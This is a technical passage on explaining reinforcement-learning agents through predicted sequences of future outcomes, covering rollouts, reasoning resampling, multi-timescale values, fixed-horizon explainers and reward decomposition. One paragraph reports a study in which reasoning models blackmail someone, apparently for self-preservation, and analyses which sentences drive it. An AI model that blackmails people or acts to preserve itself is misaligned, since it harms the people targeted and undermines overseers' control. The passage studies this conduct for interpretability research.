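This *standard error* is 0.05 for an event with probability 0.5 and 100 rollouts, so about 95% of such estimates would fall between 0.40 and 0.60. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. Comparing two actions is harder because both estimates are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is about 0.07 here, so an apparent gap of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Rare events may not appear in the rollouts. An event with a probability of 1% is absent from 37% of batches of 100 rollouts, and an explanation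 based on such a batch would give its probability as zero.

Ruggeri and colleagues also point out that any set of sampled runs covers only a fraction of the possible ones. This matters for rare events and when a user looks at runs one by one, but it matters less for averages, because the formula contains only p and N. Estimating the probability that a tank overflows at a given step takes no more rollouts for a policy with a million possible futures than for one with ten.

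### When there is no simulator

Rollouts require a way to return to the same state repeatedly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that real environments, unlike many standard test tasks, may have neither easy resets nor an accurate simulator. For example, operators cannot repeatedly return a chemical plant to an earlier state to test a different action.

Ruggeri and colleagues criticise van der Waa and colleagues for assuming a fully known environment. This is a little unfair, since the method allows for a learned transition model. But learned models usually predict one step ahead, so a longer forecast has to use each prediction as the input for the next, which carries any error forward.

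The amount of harm depends on the system. Suppose a model of a water tank is 1 mm too high at every step. If earlier errors simply persist, the forecast is 20 mm out after 20 steps. If each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%, the forecast is 57 mm out. If each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, as might happen in a tank that tends to settle at a steady level, the error never exceeds 10 mm. A drifting forecast can also reach states absent from the training data, where the model may be much less accurate. The policy also bases its later actions on the wrong water level, so the forecast may include actions that the agent would not take.

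More rollouts reduce the sampling error but do not fix any of these problems, because the average still converges to what would happen in the model's version of the world. A user who sees a smooth curve based on 10,000 runs might trust it too much. Ruggeri and colleagues consider such approximations acceptable for improving a policy but risky for explaining one, because people then need to rely on the forecast itself.

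TalkToAgent uses Kim and colleagues' simulator of their tank system to split action values over time without retraining the agent. A language model first rewrites the reward function's code to return each part of the reward separately. For the tanks, these parts are penalties for errors in the two lower water levels and a smaller penalty for abrupt changes in the pump voltages. The program then simulates the policy from the chosen state and action, and records each part at every step. In one example, the agent first concentrated on the level in the second tank and later reduced the errors in both tanks together.

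Each time step is 20 seconds and the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward 15 minutes away has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. A 15-minute forecast therefore covers nearly all of the value. A longer forecast would also be more difficult, because the target levels change about every 13 minutes and the agent's later actions depend on which targets the operator sets.

Kim and colleagues follow van der Waa and colleagues in simulating the most probable future. This works well when chance plays little part, but otherwise a single run would not equal the expectation in their formula. The simulated rewards would also not add up to the agent's own value estimate, even if both were perfect, because the agent learned by soft actor-critic, a method whose value estimates normally include a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random.

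With GPT-4.1, TalkToAgent picked the right type of explanation for about 97% of 90 sample questions. This figure doesn't measure how well the forecasts match later events, and Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves only qualitatively.

### Resampling a language model's reasoning

Language models that reason in writing before they answer are much easier to simulate. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next sentence is the action. The next state is the text with that sentence added, so nobody has to learn a transition model and no prediction errors build up. Anyone who can run the model can go back to any sentence and let it continue from there many times. This advantage disappears if the model uses tools or talks to people, since someone would then have to simulate the replies.

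Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this kind of resampling to find which sentences matter. They studied R1-Distill Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by R1, a larger model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. They chose ten mathematics problems that the smaller model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

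For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could replace it. They then compared the final answers in the two sets. A replacement with much the same meaning reveals little about the original sentence's effect, so from the second set they used only the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

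An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, found instead that the calculations matter most. The results differ because an interrupted model no longer follows its own policy. A good plan may make the right calculations almost certain to follow, but a model that has to answer straight after the plan can't do them. Resampling counts the effect of the plan because it lets the policy run to the end. Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much each sentence changes the probability that a particular later sentence appears. This is closer to an outcome sequence than the final answer is, although it tracks only whether a sentence appears, not at which step.

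Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that replacing a sentence once is often not enough to remove an idea, because the model may express it again a few sentences later. They therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. They tested this in a scenario where models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. In four reasoning models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them barely affected whether the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

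They also tried inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model had little effect on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. When the inserted text was something the model would not have written, it often continued as if the text were absent or soon contradicted it. Anyone who edits a run by hand may therefore study situations the policy would never reach.

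Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe resampling in terms of value functions. They give a reward of 1 if a continuation reaches the same final answer as the original solution, and 0 if it does not. The state value before a reasoning step is then the probability of reaching that answer, and the action value is the same probability once the model has written the step. The difference between them is called the *advantage*:

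$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

In one geometry problem, the model checked twice for a mistake in its reasoning. The first check did not change the probability of reaching its final answer. The second found a sign error in a point's position, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, even though the two steps read very much alike. Du and colleagues asked other language models to read solutions and pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that the noise in the estimates would allow.

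Du and colleagues generated 50 continuations per step, so the standard error of an advantage is at most 0.10. A rise of 42 percentage points is easy to distinguish from noise, but smaller changes are not. Du and colleagues look for places where the estimates move to a new level and stay there, because a solution may have hundreds of steps and testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. They count a step as important only if the probability that it changed the value by more than 0.1 is at least 95%.

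Resampling still takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations from each sentence of a 144-sentence solution means 14,400 runs. It also gives a series of values along one path, which shows when the final answer became likely. Getting an outcome sequence from a single sentence would require recording what happens at each later step of its continuations.

### Values at several discount factors

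There is one way to recover the timing of rewards from values without running the policy again, but it needs several values for the same state. Suppose that a policy earns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at steps 0, 1 and 2. The value is 1.0 at γ = 0.5, 2.52 at γ = 0.9 and 3 at γ = 1. Someone who knows only these three values, and that there are three steps, can write

$$\begin{aligned} r_0 + 0.5\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 &= 1.0 \\ r_0 + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_2 &= 2.52 \\ r_0 + r_1 + r_2 &= 3 \end{aligned}$$

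Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4r₁ + 0.56r₂ = 1.52, and subtracting the second from the third gives 0.1r₁ + 0.19r₂ = 0.48. Subtracting the first of these results from four times the second gives 0.2r₂ = 0.4, so r₂ = 2, r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0. In a stochastic environment, the same steps give the expected rewards.

The method works for any number of steps, with one discount factor for each. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) describes the values as a transform of the expected rewards that a fixed linear calculation can invert. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2023) applies the same type of mathematics to memory, where a full range of decay rates gives complete information about the delays between two events.

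Fewer discount factors are enough if something is already known about the rewards. Masset and colleagues tested an agent on a track of 15 states with a single reward, whose size and position varied. A second network learned to predict when the reward would come, whatever its size, from the values at γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. Three values are enough here because only the reward's size and timing are unknown. Two would be enough for the drone's treasure chest, which is worth 3.26 at γ = 0.95 and 2.62 at γ = 0.9. Dividing the second value by the first gives 0.81, which is (0.9/0.95)⁴, so the chest must be four steps away. Its undiscounted value is then 3.26/0.95⁴, or 4 points.

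The brain may do something similar. Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived between 0.6 and 9.4 seconds later. Individual dopamine neurons discounted the delay at different rates. Together, the responses of 50 of these neurons gave a better estimate of when the water was due than a model with a single discount factor did.

The equations only work if all the values belong to the same policy, and agents trained with different discount factors may make different choices. For example, an agent might have to choose between 1 point now and 2 points two steps later. At γ = 0.5, the agent takes the immediate point, and its value is 1. At γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, it waits, and its values are 1.62 and 2. Solving the equations with these values gives rewards of 2.25, −4.75 and 4.5, which match neither plan. Avoiding this error requires fixing the policy and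 learning its value at each discount factor.

The results are also very sensitive to errors in the values. Suppose that in the first example the value at γ = 0.9 is estimated as 2.55 instead of 2.52, an error of about 1%. The recovered rewards are then −0.38, 2.13 and 1.25 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The largest reward is at the wrong step, and the first step has a false penalty. The values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 are so similar that the solution depends on small differences between them, and adding more steps increases this sensitivity. Masset and colleagues use a *regularised* decoder, which favours less extreme solutions. This limits the errors but can spread a single reward over several neighbouring steps.

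Errors shared by all the values matter less. If every value is 10% too low, the recovered rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1.8, and the timing is still right. Masset and colleagues likewise found that an agent could indicate when a reward was due before it had finished learning the reward's size, if all the values started from a similar level and learned in the same way.

An ordinary trained agent has values at only one discount factor. Values at other discount factors would have to be learned from new data, so there is little reason to prefer this method to predicting the outcome at each step directly. The method makes more sense for agents that were trained with several discount factors.

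### Behaviour across many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone can learn how an agent's environment works from the agent's behaviour, without access to its values or internal calculations. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals. Each goal consists of one or more sequences of sub-goals, and the agent achieves it by completing any one sequence.

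The method is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways, and observe which it chooses. For example, to estimate how often a robot succeeds in opening a stiff door, we can tell it to press one of two buttons and then try the door 100 times. If it presses button A, it meets the goal by opening the door at most k times, and if it presses button B, by opening it more than k times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so a competent robot will press the button for the likelier result. If it presses B when k is below 30 and A when k is above 30, the door opens on about 30% of tries. Repeating this for every state, action and next state produces a complete transition model.

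Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error of each estimated probability. Let P be the true probability, n the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in a row, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The estimate P̂ then satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a perfect agent and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 with 51 sub-goals and at most 0.01 with 5,001. The result assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues also prove that we can learn nothing this way from an agent that pursues only immediate goals, because its choices could be optimal whatever the transition probabilities were.

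They tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered models. The models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. An agent that acts at random can still reveal which result is more likely by favouring one action over the other, although the resulting model is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent does not need to master such a wide range of goals.

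This is consistent with value ambiguity because Yau and colleagues' agent has one task and a number for each action, while Richens and colleagues can give their agent new tasks and watch what it does. Most agents in the explanation literature cannot accept new goals. A drone that has learned only to maximise its points will go down every time, so an observer cannot infer from its choice how often the upper path would have led to the chest.

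Even when the method works, it recovers only a model of the environment. To obtain the agent's sequence of future outcomes, one would still have to run the policy in that model, where an error of 0.10 in each transition could build up quickly. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem does not show that the agent uses such a model to plan. The recovered probabilities approximate the true ones, which may differ from what the agent expects. Recovering the agent's expectations requires the further assumption that it acts almost optimally according to its own model.

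## How can the sequence of outcomes be learned from experience?

An engineer who has a finished policy and a log of past experience but no simulator can use the log to train a second predictor. Ruggeri and colleagues do this with a method they call *Temporal Policy Decomposition*. It leaves the policy unchanged and trains an *explainer*, which takes a state and an action and predicts the sequence of outcomes up to a horizon H. The explainer learns from single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, an outcome and the next state. The engineer must also be able to look up what the policy would do in any given state.

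### From events to rewards

The user starts by choosing an outcome function. The explainer then has to learn, for each step h from 0 to H − 1,

$$O_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[o_h \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a, \pi\right]$$

where o_h is the outcome at step h of a run. For an event, each O_h is a probability. If the event can happen only once, such as picking up a particular passenger, the running total of these probabilities is the chance that it has happened by then. A tank can overflow repeatedly, so the total for overflows is the expected number of steps with an overflow and may exceed 1.

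Event probabilities can also be turned back into rewards. If the reward at each step consists of w_i points for each event i that occurs, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_h] = \sum_i w_i\, P_{i,h}$$

where P_{i,h} is the probability of event i at step h. Suppose that a taxi loses 1 point for every move and earns 20 for delivering its passenger. If at some step it has a 90% chance of still being on the road and a 30% chance of making the delivery, the expected reward is −0.9 + 0.3 × 20 = 5.1 points. Someone who saw only the 5.1 would not know whether to expect a likely small reward or an unlikely large one.

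A designer who wants to know how the expected rewards would change if a delivery earned 10 points can change the weight and recalculate them without retraining the explainers. The new figures still describe the old policy, though. An agent retrained on the new rewards might drive differently and would need new explainers. Some rewards, such as a penalty proportional to the error in a water level, also don't break down into events and need their own outcome functions.

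### Why not predict later outcomes directly?

One way to learn O_5 is to fit a predictor to the log, with each state and action as the input and the outcome five steps later as the target. This works if the policy being explained chose all the later actions. If another policy chose them, the predictor will estimate the outcomes under that policy instead.

The problem grows with the length of the sequence. Suppose the log comes from an agent that was still exploring and chose the same action as the final policy on 90% of its steps. The outcome 5 steps after an action depends on five further choices, and all five match the final policy in about 59% of cases. For an outcome 29 steps away, only about 5% of the recorded stretches (0.9²⁹) match throughout. One could discard the stretches that don't match, or weight each stretch to correct for the difference between the policies, but either way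 the estimates would depend on a small part of the data.

Gathering new data with the final policy solves this problem, but a policy that always picks the same action in a given state never tries the alternatives, so its runs contain no data about a foil. Getting that data would require forcing the foil as the first action and then letting the policy take over, which may be unacceptable in a plant.

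### Learning each horizon from the one below

Ruggeri and colleagues avoid long recorded stretches by using a method from De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*. It learns *fixed-horizon values*, which add up the outcomes over the next h steps and ignore everything later. Write F_h for the value over h steps:

$$F_h(s,a) = O_0 + \gamma\, O_1 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} O_{h-1}$$

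The value over no steps, F₀, is zero. The value over h steps is the immediate outcome plus γ times the value over h − 1 steps from the next state. After a step from s to s′ with outcome o, the explainer therefore makes the update

$$F_h(s,a) \leftarrow F_h(s,a) + \alpha\Big(o + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b|s')\, F_{h-1}(s',b) - F_h(s,a)\Big)$$

for every h from 1 to H, where α is the learning rate. The sum averages over the actions that the policy might take in s′. If the policy always takes the same action there, the explainer simply looks up that action's value.

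Only the outcome and the next state come from the log. Both depend on s and a, but not on why the agent chose a. The formula uses π for all later choices, so it doesn't matter what the agent in the log did next. The method can therefore learn about one policy from data gathered by another, which is called off-policy learning. A single exploratory step east is enough to update the estimates for going east and then following the policy. But if the log contains no example of an action in a state or in any state like it, the explainer has no basis for a prediction.

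Subtracting neighbouring values then gives the outcome at a single step:

$$O_h = \frac{F_{h+1} - F_h}{\gamma^h}$$

Suppose that a taxi picks up its passenger as soon as it has made two successful moves, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Without discounting, the fixed-horizon values are the probabilities that the pickup has happened within 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps:

| Steps covered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
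|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with one move left | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Value with two moves left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.972 | 0.9963 |
| Probability of pickup at the last of these steps, with two moves left | 0 | 0.81 | 0.162 | 0.0243 |

Each entry in the second row is calculated from the column to its left. Over three steps, for example, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, leaving one move to make in two steps, with a value of 0.99. If it fails, the taxi still has two moves to make in two steps, with a value of 0.81. The value over three steps is therefore 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972. Subtracting the two-step value of 0.81 leaves 0.162. The full outcome sequence, O₀ to O₃, is 0, 0.81, 0.162 and 0.0243. The taxi will most likely reach its passenger on the second move, and about one trip in six will take one move longer.

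The subtraction may look like a detour, but it amounts to something simple. If all horizons learn from the same steps at the same rate, subtracting one update from the next gives

$$O_h(s,a) \leftarrow O_h(s,a) + \alpha\Big(\sum_b \pi(b|s')\, O_{h-1}(s',b) - O_h(s,a)\Big)$$

The outcome h steps from now is the outcome h − 1 steps from the next state. In a table, the explainer could learn the outcome sequence in this form without storing a sum.

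This approach needs a separate set of estimates for each step of the horizon. In Yau and colleagues' version of the CartPole game, which has 324 state-action pairs, an explainer would need 9,720 entries to cover 30 steps of one outcome, against about 105,000 for a full set of belief maps. De Asis and colleagues note that a computer can update all the horizons in parallel. They also describe a version that needs less computation because it learns only every nth horizon and fills the gaps with n observed rewards. With a horizon of 64 and n = 8, it takes 15 operations per step instead of 64. An explainer that used this version could only give outcomes for blocks of eight steps, and the data within each block would again have to come from the policy being explained.

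### When the estimates converge

Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the explainer's estimates converge to the true expected outcomes if it stores them in a table. The proof is by induction, starting from F₀, which is known exactly. The estimate of F₁ is an average of observed immediate outcomes, so it converges to the true value. Once it has converged, the target for F₂ is fixed, so its estimate converges too, and so on up to F_H.

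Such a proof needs the explainer to keep updating every state-action pair indefinitely, and the learning rate to fall in a particular way:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$$

The first condition keeps the learning rate from shrinking so fast that the estimates stop changing before they reach the correct values. The second makes it shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. A rate of 1/t, where t counts the updates, meets both conditions. The policy must also stay the same while the outcomes are being learned, as it does once its own training has finished.

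De Asis and colleagues also describe a version for agents that choose their actions by fixed-horizon values. The value for each horizon then assumes the action that is best over that number of steps, so values for different horizons can reflect different policies and are unsuitable for explaining a single one. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 3 points one step later. The best value over one step is 1 and over two steps is 3. Subtracting the first value from the second would suggest that the agent gets 1 point now and 2 points at the next step, which no policy earns. In 1,000 random grid worlds, they found that the best action over a short horizon was the most likely to differ from the best action over 64 steps. The sequence would therefore be least reliable at the start, where users are most likely to look. *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021) proves that a version of this kind converges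 even if the rewards and the effects of actions change from one stage to the next, but its values are unsuitable as explanations for the same reason. To explain a policy, the update has to use the action that the policy itself would take.

### A taxi with limited fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method on a taxi that has to collect a passenger and take them to a destination with limited fuel. They trained the policy for 0.5 million steps with a discount factor of 0.99, then trained the explainers for 5 million steps with a horizon of 30, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. The discount factors can differ because the policy's factor affects what the taxi does, while the explainers only describe what happens. A user who wants the contribution to the action value can multiply each entry by 0.99^h afterwards.

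In one comparison, the taxi has 10 units of fuel in one case and 9 in the other, and the policy follows a different plan in each. The outcome sequences make the change visible. A simplified case shows why a value might not. Suppose that the trip takes ten moves and each move uses one unit of fuel. With 10 units, the taxi can drive straight to the passenger and on to the destination. With 9 units, it has to refuel first, which adds three moves:

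| Fuel | Refuels at step | Picks up at step | Delivers at step | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 3 | 9 | 18.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 17.7 |

The values count only the 20 points for the delivery. They differ by about 3% and don't indicate that the taxi will first drive somewhere else. The event probabilities would put refuelling at step 2 and the pickup at step 6, which would be a better explanation for a passenger who saw the taxi turn away. Ruggeri and colleagues also use the explainers to compare two first moves, south and east.

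Explaining the policy took ten times as much experience as learning it. The explainer needs more because it has to predict outcomes accurately for every step of the horizon and for actions that the policy never takes, while the policy only has to rank the best action first, mainly in the states that it visits. This need for experience limits where the method is practical. In the tank system of Kim and colleagues, where a step lasts 20 seconds, 5 million steps would take more than three years.

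Simulation may also need less computation where it is possible. Five million steps are enough for about 167,000 rollouts of 30 steps, or about 1,670 questions at 100 rollouts each. An explainer makes more sense if users will ask many more questions than that, need answers at once, or have no simulator.

### How accurate are the predictions?

The mean squared errors in the taxi experiment were about 0.0005 or less. The square root of 0.0005 is 0.022, so a typical error was around two percentage points or smaller. But the largest single errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.78, depending on the outcome. An error of 0.78 could mean that the explanation shows a probability of 12% for an event whose true probability is 90%.

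The two sets of figures are compatible because errors of that size must be rare. An error of 0.78 is 0.61 when squared, so at most about one prediction in 1,200 could be that far off without raising the average squared error above 0.0005. Similarly, at most 5% of predictions could be off by 0.1 or more.

However, an average like this partly reflects how easy the predictions are, because most events don't happen at most steps. If a pickup is certain to happen at exactly one of 30 steps, an explainer that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of only 0.033. The taxi explainers' error was more than 60 times smaller. But predicting zero is exactly right in states from which an event cannot occur within the horizon, and the more of these states there are, the less impressive a small average is. Users are also more likely to ask about a state when the agent does something unusual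 in an unusual situation, which is where the explainer has had the least training.

Ruggeri and colleagues observe that the explainers tend to underestimate, which they attribute to every estimate starting at zero and rising only as the explainer learns. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so an estimate of an immediate outcome still has 35% of its initial error after 10 updates and about 1% after 44.

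Later outcomes take longer because the information has to travel back through the horizons. Consider an event that is certain to happen at the end of a fixed route. Suppose that the explainer updates every state on the route once per round, using the estimates from the previous round. The predicted probability, which should be 1, develops like this:

| Rounds of updates | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
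| Event at step 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Event at step 9 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Event at step 29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

After 100 rounds, the explainer would give a probability of 55% to an event that is certain to happen at step 9, and it would not predict a certain event at step 29 at all. A user could easily mistake the missing prediction for a forecast that nothing will happen. With 10,000 state-action pairs, 5 million steps would update each pair 500 times on average, but some pairs would be updated thousands of times and others hardly at all.

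In *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) analyse the same process for explainers that learn the whole distribution of the total over h steps. An initial error at horizon h disappears once the updates have passed it down h levels. The speed depends on the learning rate and on how often training visits the rarest state. If training visits that state half as often, the error takes about twice as long to disappear.

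One form of underestimation is simple to check for. If an event is bound to happen within the horizon, its probabilities should add up to 1, so a total of 0.6 means that the explainer has not finished learning. The check doesn't work for events that may never happen, which include most accidents.

A higher learning rate would speed up the early stages but leave more noise. With a constant rate, recent experience always counts for more than older experience, so the estimates never stop fluctuating. For an immediate event with probability p, the standard deviation of the estimate after long training is

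$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\; p(1-p)}$$

At α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, this error is 0.11, about the same as the standard error from 19 rollouts. Kaya and Hashemi prove that more training does not remove this kind of error, and De Asis and colleagues saw it in a small random-walk task, where the errors for short horizons soon stopped falling. The convergence theorem requires a falling learning rate, so it does not cover the constant rate that Ruggeri and colleagues used. Noise alone is unlikely to explain an error of 0.78, because a single update can move an event probability by at most 0.1. Rarely visited states are a more likely cause.

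Discounting can add further error, because recovering O_h from discounted values requires dividing the difference between the two values by γ^h, which magnifies any error in that difference. If the difference is wrong by 0.01, the error in the outcome at step 29 is 0.013 at γ = 0.99, 0.044 at γ = 0.95 and 0.21 at γ = 0.9. This problem arises when the values come from separate training runs or from a neural network, but not in a table where all horizons learn together, because the errors in neighbouring values then largely cancel. Training without discounting, as in the taxi experiment, avoids the division, and a sum over 30 steps stays finite even in a task that never ends.

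### How much lies beyond the horizon?

Even a perfect explainer omits everything after its last step. The omitted value is at most γ^H/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and H is the horizon. For the taxi policy, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 30 steps, this bound is 74 out of a largest possible value of 100, so the sequence could leave out nearly three quarters of what it is supposed to explain. The bound falls below 1 only when the horizon reaches 459 steps.

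That worst case requires a task that never ends, whereas a taxi's trip ends when it delivers the passenger, and all outcomes after that are zero. If the trip is certain to end within 30 steps, the sequence is complete. Otherwise, the limit shrinks in proportion to the chance that the trip is still under way:

$$\text{omitted value} \le \Pr(\text{still running at step } H) \times \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

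If the trip has a 2% chance of lasting longer than 30 steps, the omitted value is at most 1.5. An explainer can estimate this chance itself if the end of the trip is one of its outcomes. In the example with two moves to the pickup, the pickup probabilities add up to 0.9963 after four steps, so later steps can add at most 0.0037.

A chemical plant or a telephone network doesn't have this advantage, because it is supposed to keep running. Extending the horizon from 30 to 459 steps would require 15 times as many estimates, and information about the last step would have to pass through 459 levels. The longer horizon would also require more data. For the distribution of total reward, Kaya and Hashemi show that the number of steps of experience needed for a given accuracy in points can grow with the cube of the horizon, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Doubling the horizon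 could then require eight times as much experience.

For many purposes, a user won't want 459 entries. An operator who asks about the next ten minutes needs only a ten-minute horizon, and leaving out later value doesn't make the answer wrong. The omission matters when the user wants to know why the agent chose an action, since the reason may come after the last step. Comparing the discounted sum of the sequence with the policy's own action value gives some warning of this. A large gap means either that much of the value comes later or that one of the two estimates is inaccurate.

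### From tables to neural networks

A table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible if the state consists of continuous measurements. A neural network can cover such states by treating similar ones alike. However, ordinary value learning may become unstable when it combines this approximation with off-policy data and updates that use its own estimates for later states as targets. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*, and an explainer trained on a log of another agent's behavior involves all three.

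A very small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a predictor has a single weight w and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next as 2w. There are no rewards, so the right weight is zero. If the data contain only steps from the first state to the second, each update of an ordinary value function is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w)$$

At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098. After 100 updates, w is more than 11,000 times its starting value. Raising the estimate for the first state also raises the estimate for the second, which is the target, so the target keeps moving away.

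With fixed-horizon values, each horizon has its own weight, so no estimate serves as its own target. The target for w₁ is the observed reward, which is zero, so w₁ shrinks towards zero. The target for w₂ is 2γw₁, so w₂ shrinks towards zero too. De Asis and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task in which ordinary off-policy learning diverges. Over 1,000 runs with 100 horizons, the fixed-horizon estimates grew at first and then consistently settled at the correct value of zero.

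De Asis and colleagues also trained a deep network on Lunar Lander with 64 horizons. The horizons shared the network's hidden layers, which saves computation but weakens the argument for stability, because an update for one horizon can change the others. The agent still learned more steadily than a DQN when neither used a *target network*, a frozen copy of the network that normally keeps the targets from moving too quickly. Without discounting, the DQN diverged immediately. These results show that a network can learn many horizons at once, but not that it would explain another policy accurately, because the agents chose their own actions. In one randomly chosen episode, though, the predicted returns matched the actual returns fairly well.

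Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a network can fit each target only to within 0.01. The value over one step may then be wrong by 0.01, the value over two steps by 0.02, and the value over 30 steps by 0.3. The outcome at step 29 is the difference between the values over 30 and 29 steps, so it could be wrong by up to 0.59. This is the worst case, and errors will often cancel, but good predictions for the first few steps are still no evidence of good predictions for the last. De Asis and colleagues prove a theorem for general predictors, but it assumes that training always gets within a fixed distance of its target. They acknowledge that neural networks don't meet this condition in general, though the networks often find good solutions in practice.

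A table is not enough for the intended applications. Ruggeri's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Optimization*, presents Temporal Policy Decomposition. One problem in the thesis is how to tilt antennas so that a mobile network has both good coverage and enough capacity. Such a network has far too many possible conditions to list in a table.

In a later thesis, Salomonsson extended the method so that the explainer predicts a full distribution of outcomes at each step instead of an average. He tested it on CartPole and on antenna tilt in a simulated network from Ericsson. The explainer can describe a finished policy, or the agent can use it to choose actions, which worked about as well as standard methods. Towers and colleagues also built the predictions into the agent, by changing its value network to predict the next N rewards.

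## Can an agent be built to predict its own next rewards?

An ordinary DQN's network produces one number for each action. In *Temporal Reward Decomposition*, Towers and colleagues replace that number with a list of N + 1 numbers. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last covers all later rewards. In a game with four actions, an agent that predicts 40 steps ahead has 164 outputs instead of 4. To choose an action, the agent adds up each list and takes the action with the largest sum.

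Ruggeri and colleagues train an explainer that is separate from the policy, so its mistakes don't affect what the agent does. In an agent built to predict its own next rewards, the predictions determine which action it chooses, much as they do in Lin and colleagues' agents with embedded features. The list of predictions adds up exactly to the agent's own action value, however short the list is, because the remainder includes whatever the other entries leave out.

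### Building a training target

Suppose N = 3 and γ = 0.9, and the agent has just earned 1 point and arrived in a new state. The first row below is the network's list for the best action in that state. The last row is the target for the action the agent just took.

| | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List for the new state | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
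| Discounted | 0 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 2.97 |
| Shifted, last two merged | | 0 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2.97 |
| Observed reward inserted | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 3.97 |

Everything in the list is one step further away when seen from the old state, so each entry is multiplied by 0.9 and moves one place to the right. The third reward now lies beyond the reach of the list and joins the remainder. The observed reward fills the empty first place. Numbering the entries from 0 to N, we can write the target y as

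$$y_0 = r \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^{+}) \;\text{ for } 1 \le i \le N-1 \qquad y_N = \gamma\big(q_{N-1}(s',a^{+}) + q_N(s',a^{+})\big)$$

where q_i is the network's entry i and a⁺ is the action with the largest sum in the new state s′. The loss, which training tries to reduce, compares the list with its target entry by entry:

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \big(q_i(s,a) - y_i\big)^2$$

If the game ends at this step, the target is the observed reward followed by zeros.

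All entries in the target come from the same action, a⁺, which avoids the Hybrid Reward Architecture's mistake of combining plans that the agent can't carry out together.

The agent learns the first N entries in the same way as the outcome sequences of the previous section, each from the entry before it. The remainder, however, appears in its own target, so it is subject to the feedback that can make ordinary value learning unstable. It also counts towards the sum, so an error in it can change the agent's actions and therefore the rewards that the other entries predict.

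### Why the sum alone is not enough

The target in the example adds up to 3.97, which is also the ordinary DQN target, 1 + 0.9 × 3.3. The sum of the outputs can therefore be trained with the ordinary loss, without specifying how it is split between them. When Towers and colleagues tried this, the outputs did not converge to the expected rewards.

The ordinary loss is the squared difference between the sum and 3.97. It is zero for the correct list, but also for 3.97, 0, 0, 0 and for 100, −96.03, 0, 0. Training can't tell these lists apart, because the derivative of the loss is the same for every entry:

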